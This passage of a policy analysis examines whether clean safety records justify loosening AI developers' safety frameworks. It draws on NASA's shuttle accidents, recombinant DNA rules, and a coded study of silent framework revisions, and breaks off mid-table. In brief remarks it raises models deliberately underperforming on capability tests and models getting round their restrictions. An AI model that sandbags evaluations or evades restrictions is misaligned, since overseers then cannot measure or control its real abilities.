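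The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, with 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a clean record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

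If 300 deployments of an AI system pass without a failure, the record is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%. A developer would need about 30,000 clean deployments to lower this upper limit to 1 in 10,000. These figures are limits rather than estimates, since a system with a true failure rate of zero would produce the same record.

For catastrophes, the year may be a more natural unit than the deployment. Three years passed between Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, and September 2026. The shortcut fails for so few trials, but the full equation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, at 95% confidence. Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot, by themselves, rule out a 63% chance of one per year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower must come from something other than the clean record.

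Bayesian statisticians include such reasons in a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before anyone looked at the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the prior, because priors designed to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. For example, after 300 clean trials, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%.

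According to the article, using the 95% limit out of caution can also lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a developer has used an old content filter in 300 launches and a new one in 30, all without a failure. The limits on their failure rates are 1% and 10%, so a manager who treats them as estimates will keep the old filter, even if the engineers know that the new one blocks everything the old one does and more.

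### Why AI deployments break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the trials are independent and that somebody notices every failure, but none of these assumptions holds for AI deployments.

A developer keeps replacing its model with a more capable one, whereas a surgeon repeats much the same operation. If the 301st launch is the first of a model that can help someone build a weapon, the 300 before it are poor evidence about that danger. Developers include capability thresholds in their safety frameworks because they expect the danger to grow. If safeguards improved faster than capabilities, the record would overstate the risk, but the record cannot show whether they did.

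Uses of a model are not independent, because every copy has the same weaknesses. Suppose 30 customers each run one task 1,000 times without a failure. The developer has 30,000 clean uses, but if each customer's task either works safely every time or fails every time, they count as only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 10% rather than 0.01%. Attackers make this worse, because a person who finds a way past a safeguard can repeat it and share it. A clean record from before the discovery would provide almost no evidence about the failure rate in the week after it.

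If people notice only one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate is five times higher, so 300 apparently clean deployments are compatible with a rate of up to 5% (3 ÷ (300 × 0.2)). Some harms would also come to light late, because someone who gets help with a weapon this year may not use it for several years, and a thief who copies a model's weights has good reason to keep quiet.

People can also notice a smaller share of failures as an organisation becomes less careful. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's research on problems during two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. Near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when NASA gave safety more priority over other goals. A fall in reported problems at an AI developer could therefore mean that its models had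 become safer or that its staff had stopped reporting problems.

### How people react to a lucky escape

Near misses are more informative than uneventful periods because they show how a failure could happen. Psychological experiments suggest that people often learn the wrong lesson from them.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its staff this way will rarely examine its near misses.

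The second set of studies tested what people do after learning about near misses. Participants decided how to operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

This could be sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than it looked. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of wheel failure in a storm is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, an average of 40%. After one safe trip, the lower figure becomes twice as likely as the higher one, and the average drops to 33%. But if engineers already know from extensive data that the chance is 40%, one safe trip should change almost nothing. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people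 were not necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability, but felt safer with much the same estimate.

Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises a later study in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters about flood insurance. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than those who had not, with some choosing none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

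The effect depends partly on how people interpret the near miss. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes the researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, where people think good work prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, where they think only luck did. The same event can support either reading. If a colleague happens to cancel a model's faulty payment update a minute before it runs, a developer could praise its alert staff or conclude that its approval process had failed.

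These experiments tested individuals who had no colleagues to challenge them and no procedure to follow. A developer that requires a written review after every near miss may do better. But the results weaken the assumption, which the planned learning view needs, that an organisation will draw the right conclusion from its near misses. They also suggest that wrong conclusions will usually lead to looser rules.

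### How NASA came to accept growing damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber seals called O-rings should have kept the gas in. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but a second ring had held each time. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy* explains that NASA waived its requirements for the seals and accepted minimal erosion instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried to solve the problem by using a heat-resistant putty as extra sealant, and their repairs appeared to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

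In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why engineers came to accept damage on shuttle flights. She calls the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually begin to treat departures from expected performance as normal. Engineers could easily misread the warnings in three ways. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a damaged one and convince engineers that they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because damage beyond the accepted range occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took frequent damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the damage did not threaten the flight.

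On this account, nobody had to be reckless. Vaughan points out that NASA always halted flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. It did not halt them to study thoroughly an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, because it had a schedule to keep and needed funding from Congress every year. The agency's structure also kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was.

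Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle programme had completed 24 missions without losing a vehicle. Under the same equation as before, 24 clean flights are compatible with a loss rate of nearly 12%, or about one flight in eight. The programme then flew 87 successful missions before Columbia broke apart in 2003. Those 87 flights alone were still compatible with a loss rate of over 3%. The cause of the Columbia accident was a piece of insulating foam. Foam had also struck shuttles on earlier missions, and days after the accident the programme's manager said of it, "We were comfortable with it."

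NASA had physical evidence of a fault after many flights, so its mistake was worse than reading too much into a clean record. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a model that gets round its restrictions in test after test without hurting anyone, until staff come to see this as normal. Anthropic did the opposite in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after cybersecurity incidents that summer. But normalisation is hard to detect from published policies, because standards can slip for years through waivers that leave the text unchanged.

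### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Recombinant DNA research is a more encouraging case of an organisation loosening rules before any accident. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* called K-12. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. Participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk.

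The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to a sealed facility at P4, and required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. They banned a few kinds of work, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. Nobody had traced an illness to the research, so the committee that wrote the rules had to guess at the danger. For example, it required stricter precautions for primate DNA than for frog DNA, on the theory that DNA from our closer relatives was more likely to harm us.

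NIH relaxed these rules in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some classes of experiment and lowered the precautions for others. A year later, NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment. By 1982 it had exempted most routine experiments and replaced the prohibitions with a requirement for special review. It kept the rules compulsory for the institutions it funded, although the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell had proposed making them voluntary.

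Much of the evidence for these changes concerned the hazard itself. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Volunteers had swallowed the strain, but it had not colonised their intestines. Other researchers had tried and failed to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria. The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH that participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. That same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium given an unmodified animal gene would usually be unable to make the protein.

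NIH also arranged a direct test. Researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. If the original fear was right, some of the mice should have caught the virus. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying single copies of the viral DNA infected none of them.

Critics disputed how much this evidence showed. The biologists Jonathan King and Richard Goldstein told NIH that the Falmouth meeting had not reached agreement on the separate risk that K-12 might pass its new DNA to wild strains better suited to living in people. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, writing in *Nature* in 1979, questioned whether the polyoma experiments had assessed all the risks, since some preparations with linked copies of the viral DNA had infected mice. The historian Susan Wright later argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that officials had generalised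 from narrow evidence about epidemics, under pressure from scientists and companies that feared falling behind foreign competitors.

Wright's argument shows that good evidence and competitive pressure can favour the same policy change. Supporters of relaxing the rules also cited the growing number of experiments that had made nobody ill. This was the weakest part of their case, because a mild or delayed illness could easily have escaped notice. The experiments on K-12 were much stronger evidence, but they justified relaxing the rules only for K-12.

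### New evidence and time that passed quietly

An organisation may loosen a rule because it has learned something about the hazard or because time has passed without an accident. The two reasons differ in how likely the organisation would be to observe the same thing if the danger were serious.

Suppose a regulator thinks an activity is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. A quiet year has a probability of 90% in the first case and 99% in the second, so it favours the safer possibility by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90). Now suppose the regulator runs an experiment that would reveal the greater danger nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. A clean result has a probability of 10% if the greater danger is real and 100% if it is not, so it favours the safer possibility by a factor of 10. The regulator would have to wait about 24 quiet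 years for equally strong evidence (1.1²⁴ ≈ 10).

The polyoma test was more like the experiment than like the years without an incident, because the mice could have fallen ill. AI developers have fewer results of this kind. By the time Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk ended, more powerful models already existed. The biologists didn't have this problem, because their results still applied to K-12 after the study ended. Evidence that one AI model is safe may not apply to the next, so a developer that wants to loosen a rule permanently also needs evidence about future models, or about a safeguard that will continue to work on them.

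Many of the looser rules of 2023 to 2026 do not rest on either kind of reason. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause mainly because competitors might not pause, the European Union postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards were late, and Microsoft matched its review schedule to the law. These reasons concern a rule's effect or burden. They may be good reasons, but they would apply equally if the hazard were larger than anyone had thought. None of these organisations justified its decision by citing a lack of past failures. That lack may still have made the decisions easier, because there were no victims of a catastrophe to object.

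### Whether frameworks claim too much confidence

If a clean record proves so little, developers need another basis for believing their precautions are adequate. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers don't have one. The essay reviews five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are generally pessimistic about advanced AI.

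Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that several frameworks treat measured ability as actual ability, although tests can miss something. An evaluation shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but users may later get more out of it, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. To illustrate the problem, they add the missing qualifications to the developers' own sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, they insert "we assess to", because the company can only act on the risks it detects.

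Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks list particular dangers without estimating the total risk. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, yet left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that developers who understand a risk poorly should report high uncertainty rather than omit it. They want developers to publish probabilities, even rough ones, for known and unknown dangers, and to say how much remaining risk they would accept. They expect that honest figures would make continued development look reckless, and suspect that this is why developers don't publish them.

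The criticism of tests is convincing, and it applies directly to the planned learning view, since a developer that learns from evaluations can learn only what those evaluations detect. Some details are out of date. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, although its August 2026 estimate for misaligned models was "low" rather than a number.

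The demand for numbers is less straightforward, because a published number can be as overconfident as a vague sentence, though it at least gives critics something definite to check. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. But when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the Challenger accident, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The 24 successful flights before the accident could not show which estimate was right, because there was a 79% chance of that many successes even if the engineers were correct. Supporting the managers' figure from flight experience alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

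Defenders of early rules can accept much of this criticism and still argue that waiting for failures to provide better evidence would be worse. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), notes that the institutions for nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades of experience. He thinks AI governance can't develop the same way, because the possible harm is greater and there may be less time to respond. Its rules and institutions will have to work before anyone has collected much incident data.

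Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for specified scenarios. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and drills would test them. Organisations could then revise their plans as well as their estimates of how likely a disaster is. For example, a drill might show that two companies each expect the other to warn hospitals, which is a fault in their plans even if the scenario never happens.

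This reply does not fully answer Collman and colleagues, who think a developer that cannot show the total risk is acceptable should stop, even if nothing has failed. It is a better answer to the view that a developer needs a record of accidents before it may tighten a rule. It does not support loosening a rule on the same thin evidence, because doing so by mistake could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas an unnecessary precaution usually wastes time and money.

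Even so, a developer that tightens its rules at every faint warning takes a risk too. Mengesha points out that false alarms make warnings less credible and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. If a threshold repeatedly halts harmless models, the developer may loosen or drop it before a dangerous model appears.

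## Whether revisions tighten or loosen commitments, and how much is disclosed

Mistakenly loosening a safety rule is usually worse than mistakenly tightening one, so it matters which way developers have revised their frameworks and whether readers could tell. The five explanations lead to different expectations on both points, but these are inferences, because none of the theories was developed to explain changelogs.

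If revisions are planned learning, we would expect developers to tighten some rules and loosen others, depending on what they learned. We would also expect them to report both kinds of change equally openly, because outsiders cannot check a lesson that nobody reports. The garbage can view also suggests that some revisions will tighten rules and others will loosen them. On that view, which changes reach the changelog would depend on who happened to write it, not on whether a change makes the developer look good.

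The competition view predicts that developers will loosen the commitments that put them at the greatest disadvantage and tighten those that attract customers or staff. They would have good reason to publicise the tightening more. The view based on law and imitation predicts that developers will add many commitments, mainly to procedures that regulators and peers expect. If developers also practise decoupling (displaying formal rules that differ from what they do), it predicts that they will say less about changes that look bad.

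The policy window view makes no prediction about companies' frameworks. For governments, it explains when policies are revised better than whether the revisions tighten or loosen commitments. It isn't needed to explain the disclosure of amendments to laws, because legislatures have to publish them anyway.

### How Zhu compared the versions

Most of the evidence comes from Zhu's September 2026 study. Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, nine companion documents, and whatever each developer had published about each revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For most of the pairs left out, Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

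For each commitment in the older text, the coders looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one. They recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. They also recorded new commitments.

The codebook ranks commitments by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice rank highest, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because the list sets the scope of the rule, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates it. The coders counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

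To measure disclosure, the coders asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced. If the developer mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. Zhu calculates two silent revision rates:

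- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### Anthropic's version 3.0 as a worked example

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them, strengthened four, and left nine without a material change. It also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

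Anthropic announced 28 of these 86 changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 0.67. The lenient rate, which counts only the 27 that were not announced at all, is 0.31.

One of the silent changes removed Anthropic's promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. One of the partly announced changes affected full reassessments of models, which version 2.2 required after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped the computing power trigger.

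The coders were fairly generous about what counted as announced, even for the strict rate. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic announced the promise's removal, in the passage Zhu quotes, by saying only that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu accepted this because Anthropic had identified the type of commitment and the direction of the change.

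### How much developers disclosed

The table gives Zhu's results for all twelve pairs. Weakenings include removals and relocations. The count of additions for Naver is too high, because its first version is public only as a summary.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakenings | Strengthenings | Additions | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
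| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to Feb 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of Feb 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
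| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

In the eight revisions that developers explained, they announced 140 of 392 material changes, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of changes left unannounced is 64% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

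Longer explanations were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about 14,000 words long, and most of it explains why the company changed the policy. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate, 48%, and an itemised account of only 358 words. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says it expects the text to be "revised significantly over time", wording that fits planned learning. But it fully announced only three of its 21 material changes, the smallest share of any developer that published an account of its changes.

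Redlines solve part of this problem. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks all five material changes, four of which Zhu classes as weakenings. The two written summaries published with it leave two of the five unannounced on the strict reading. Readers of the redline still have to work out whether each edit tightens or loosens the policy.

Disclosure changed little after California began requiring developers to justify material changes. The strict disclosure rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Zhu doesn't treat this as evidence that the law failed, but points out that a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

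A developer can also change its rules without issuing a new version. In early 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its first framework but kept the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled its rivals.

### How often developers loosened their commitments

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out, so no single company accounts for the result. This is evidence against the garbage can view, because chance meetings of problems and solutions should not push so many developers in the same direction.

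However, the 75% leaves out additions, because a new commitment has no earlier version to compare it with. Developers added 173 commitments. With these included, weakenings are 230 of 479 material changes, or 48%. Not every addition makes a framework much stricter, since a new sentence with "may" in it counts as a commitment. But the frameworks gained new commitments while losing or softening old ones, roughly as the view from law and imitation predicts.

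The coding rules also leave more room for weakening than for strengthening. A commitment that begins with "we will" is already at the top of the scale of obligation, so changing the verb can only weaken it. Developers can still strengthen it in other ways, such as widening its scope, but the 75% figure is probably due in part to how firmly they worded their first versions.

OpenAI's 2025 revision shows that the count is a poor guide to quality. Thirty of its 32 changes to existing commitments weakened them. In the beta version, for example, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The new version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, and that several praised OpenAI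 for publishing it and noted improvements.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Zhu counts 17 weakenings, seven strengthenings and eight additions in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework. The company fully announced none of the weakenings, and its announcement makes the framework seem stricter by presenting a new threshold for manipulation and wider safety reviews. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as AI progress substantially accelerating, for example doubling, from its 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", although the company described its definitions as "sharpened". Version 3.0 is therefore weaker evidence of planned learning than the announcement suggests.

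*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, gives further examples from the same revision. Google DeepMind had promised it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough. It now says it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

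By contrast, in the next revision, version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened (ten against six), and added 11. It fully announced eight of the strengthenings but none of the weakenings. The revision with the lowest strict rate therefore also had the largest gap between the shares of strengthenings and weakenings that were fully announced.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Its silent revision rate is therefore undefined, and the overall figures leave out the developer that disclosed least. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate for all twelve pairs would be 71% (340 of 480) and the lenient rate 43% (206 of 480).

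In its second draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) said that it planned to publish an update within three months, but the update came after six. Stelling and colleagues found that the draft committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards, whereas the August version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), did not. In the draft, xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, which the August version weakened to "may notify". The August version also omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

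xAI's February text was openly a draft, for models the company had not yet begun to develop, and softening a draft is less serious than withdrawing a rule in force. But in the June 2026 revision, xAI weakened 24 existing commitments and strengthened ten. The small revision of December 2025, which California's new law probably prompted, mostly added or strengthened commitments. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with that law.

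### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu uses an idea from Vaughan's work on NASA to explain why disclosure is generally patchy. Under what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, specialisation prevents any one part of an organisation from seeing how its small departures from the rules add up. Similarly, the people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make. They describe the revision by theme, for example as making safeguards less prescriptive, and overlook many of the individual commitments that changed as a result.

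This explanation fits the large number of partly announced changes and Anthropic's revision of October 2024. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, although Anthropic at least partly announced 67 of that revision's 79 material changes. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training.

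On the strict reading, developers did not fully announce 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). In seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings. Structural secrecy gives no reason to expect this difference. Zhu attributes it to decoupling, since an organisation that cares how its formal rules look to outsiders will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

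The evidence for decoupling is weaker than these figures suggest. On the lenient reading, developers were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily produce. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a change whether it was a weakening or a strengthening, but they were less likely to acknowledge the direction when it was a weakening. In its changelog, for example, Microsoft described halving the minimum frequency of its discussions of improvements as "adjusting" the schedule.

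Zhu also compares a rule with the developer's description of it, not with what staff do. The pattern resembles decoupling, but it could exist at a company that follows its framework fully.

Neither pattern is evidence that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu suggests that people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. Someone who had spent months designing a risk report would probably mention it and forget a deleted sentence about computing power, whether or not the deletion was embarrassing. Developers were also more open about changes to what a test result obliges them to do (a strict non-disclosure rate of 53%) than about changes to internal governance (78%). The opposite would be more likely if they had been trying to conceal the most important changes.

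### Whether a weakening can correct a bad rule

Zhu's study counts any change that loosens a commitment as a weakening, even if the old rule was useless or harmful. The numerical limit on lying that xAI dropped in June 2026 may have been of little use. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK, the honesty test on which xAI based the limit, "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If that is right, xAI gave up little protection by dropping the limit.

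But xAI replaced the limit with a general formula rather than a better test. A correction should normally replace the faulty rule with something that does the same job better, or explain why that job is unnecessary.

Some good corrections make a framework less demanding. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks partly on whether the developer can realistically meet its commitments and whether it keeps revising them. It also proposes grading credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the developer follows it. Removing a promise that a company could keep only by stopping work might improve the grade for realistic commitments but lower the grade for credibility.

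Stelling and colleagues also accept that a developer may learn that a commitment was badly calibrated, or improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text. They think outsiders can't easily tell such adaptation from backsliding without a changelog that gives reasons. Unexplained changes are a problem for the planned learning view, because a developer that has discovered a bad rule has little reason not to say so. Anthropic did explain why it gave up its general promise to pause, but for most weakenings the developer's account doesn't even show whether the rule became stricter or looser.

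### How reliable the counts are

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 codes. Zhu then ran the model three more times, re-examined the 249 rows where the runs disagreed with the existing codes, and had new instances of the model code those rows again without access to the answers. Anthropic makes Claude, so the model coded the policies of its developer and its developer's rivals.

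Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. On whether the developer had announced it, agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which is also where weakenings and strengthenings differ.

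The lenient rate was especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination, mainly because Zhu reclassified about eighty silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%, so these two figures are more reliable.

Eight revisions are also a small basis for claims about disclosure. If direction made no difference, weakenings would be silent more often than strengthenings in at least seven of eight revisions about 3.5% of the time (9 ÷ 256). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the comparisons rest on very few strengthenings. Anthropic's version 3.0 had only four, and 77% of its weakenings were silent, compared with 75% of its strengthenings.

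Another problem is that every commitment counts equally. Microsoft's move from discussing its framework twice a year to once a year counted as one weakening, and so did Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training until a model's security was good enough. So the 75% measures how often developers loosened commitments, not how much protection anyone lost. No one has measured other industries' safety standards in the same way, so it's unclear whether a silent revision rate of 64% is unusual.

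### SaferAI's scores for whole frameworks

Unlike Zhu, who measured how frameworks changed, Stelling and colleagues measured how strong they are. They scored the twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer defines the greatest risk it will accept for each kind of danger. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

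Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an unrealistic standard. The scores also have limits, because a developer earns credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model, and because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

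Anthropic's 34% score was for version 2.2, and it later weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the commitments in that version. Cohere has never issued a second version, so it has weakened nothing, but it promised much less to begin with. A count of weakenings alone would make Cohere look like the more dependable company. Scores and counts of weakenings are more useful together, and Stelling and colleagues combined them on a small scale by rescoring the developers that revised their frameworks during the study. The changes they list for xAI and Google DeepMind all lowered scores, for example on outside verification and the definition of thresholds.

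The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their wider conduct as well as their frameworks. Anthropic again came first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. These changes are consistent with the companies' latest revisions, in which Meta mostly added commitments and xAI mostly weakened its own. But the index covers six areas, including technical research and governance, so the revisions may have had little effect on either company's rank.

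## What came before each revision

Developers explain few of their changes in detail, but almost every revision has a date. The possible explanations for a revision differ on what should have happened shortly before it, so timing is another way to test them.

If developers revise their frameworks because they have learned something, revisions should follow test results or reviews. If they revise because of competition, revisions should follow a rival's move, such as the launch of a better model. If they revise because of the law, revisions should come shortly before a deadline. On the garbage can view, revisions follow any occasion for a decision, so a scheduled review or a new executive would fit as well as a launch. The policy window view concerns governments and implies nothing about when developers revise.

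### Eleven revisions and the 90 days around them

The table lists events from the 90 days before each of eleven revisions, ten of them published and one that OpenAI has announced but not published. For deadlines, it covers the 90 days after the revision instead, because a company preparing for a law should act before the law applies. It includes incidents only if they happened at the developer that made the revision and were of the kind its policy covers. An empty cell means only that no relevant dated event is known.

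| Revision | Own tests or reviews | A rival's launch | Deadline ahead | Change of leadership | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | | OpenAI's o1-preview, Sep | | New Responsible Scaling Officer, announced with the revision | |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, 4 Feb 2025 | First version applied to Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek's R1, Jan | Paris summit, 10 Feb (voluntary) | | |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb | DeepSeek's R1, Jan | | | |
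| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | Deep research, Feb | DeepSeek's R1, Jan | | | |
| xAI, 20 Aug 2025 | Grok 4 past the draft's cyber thresholds, July | OpenAI's GPT-5, Aug | | | |
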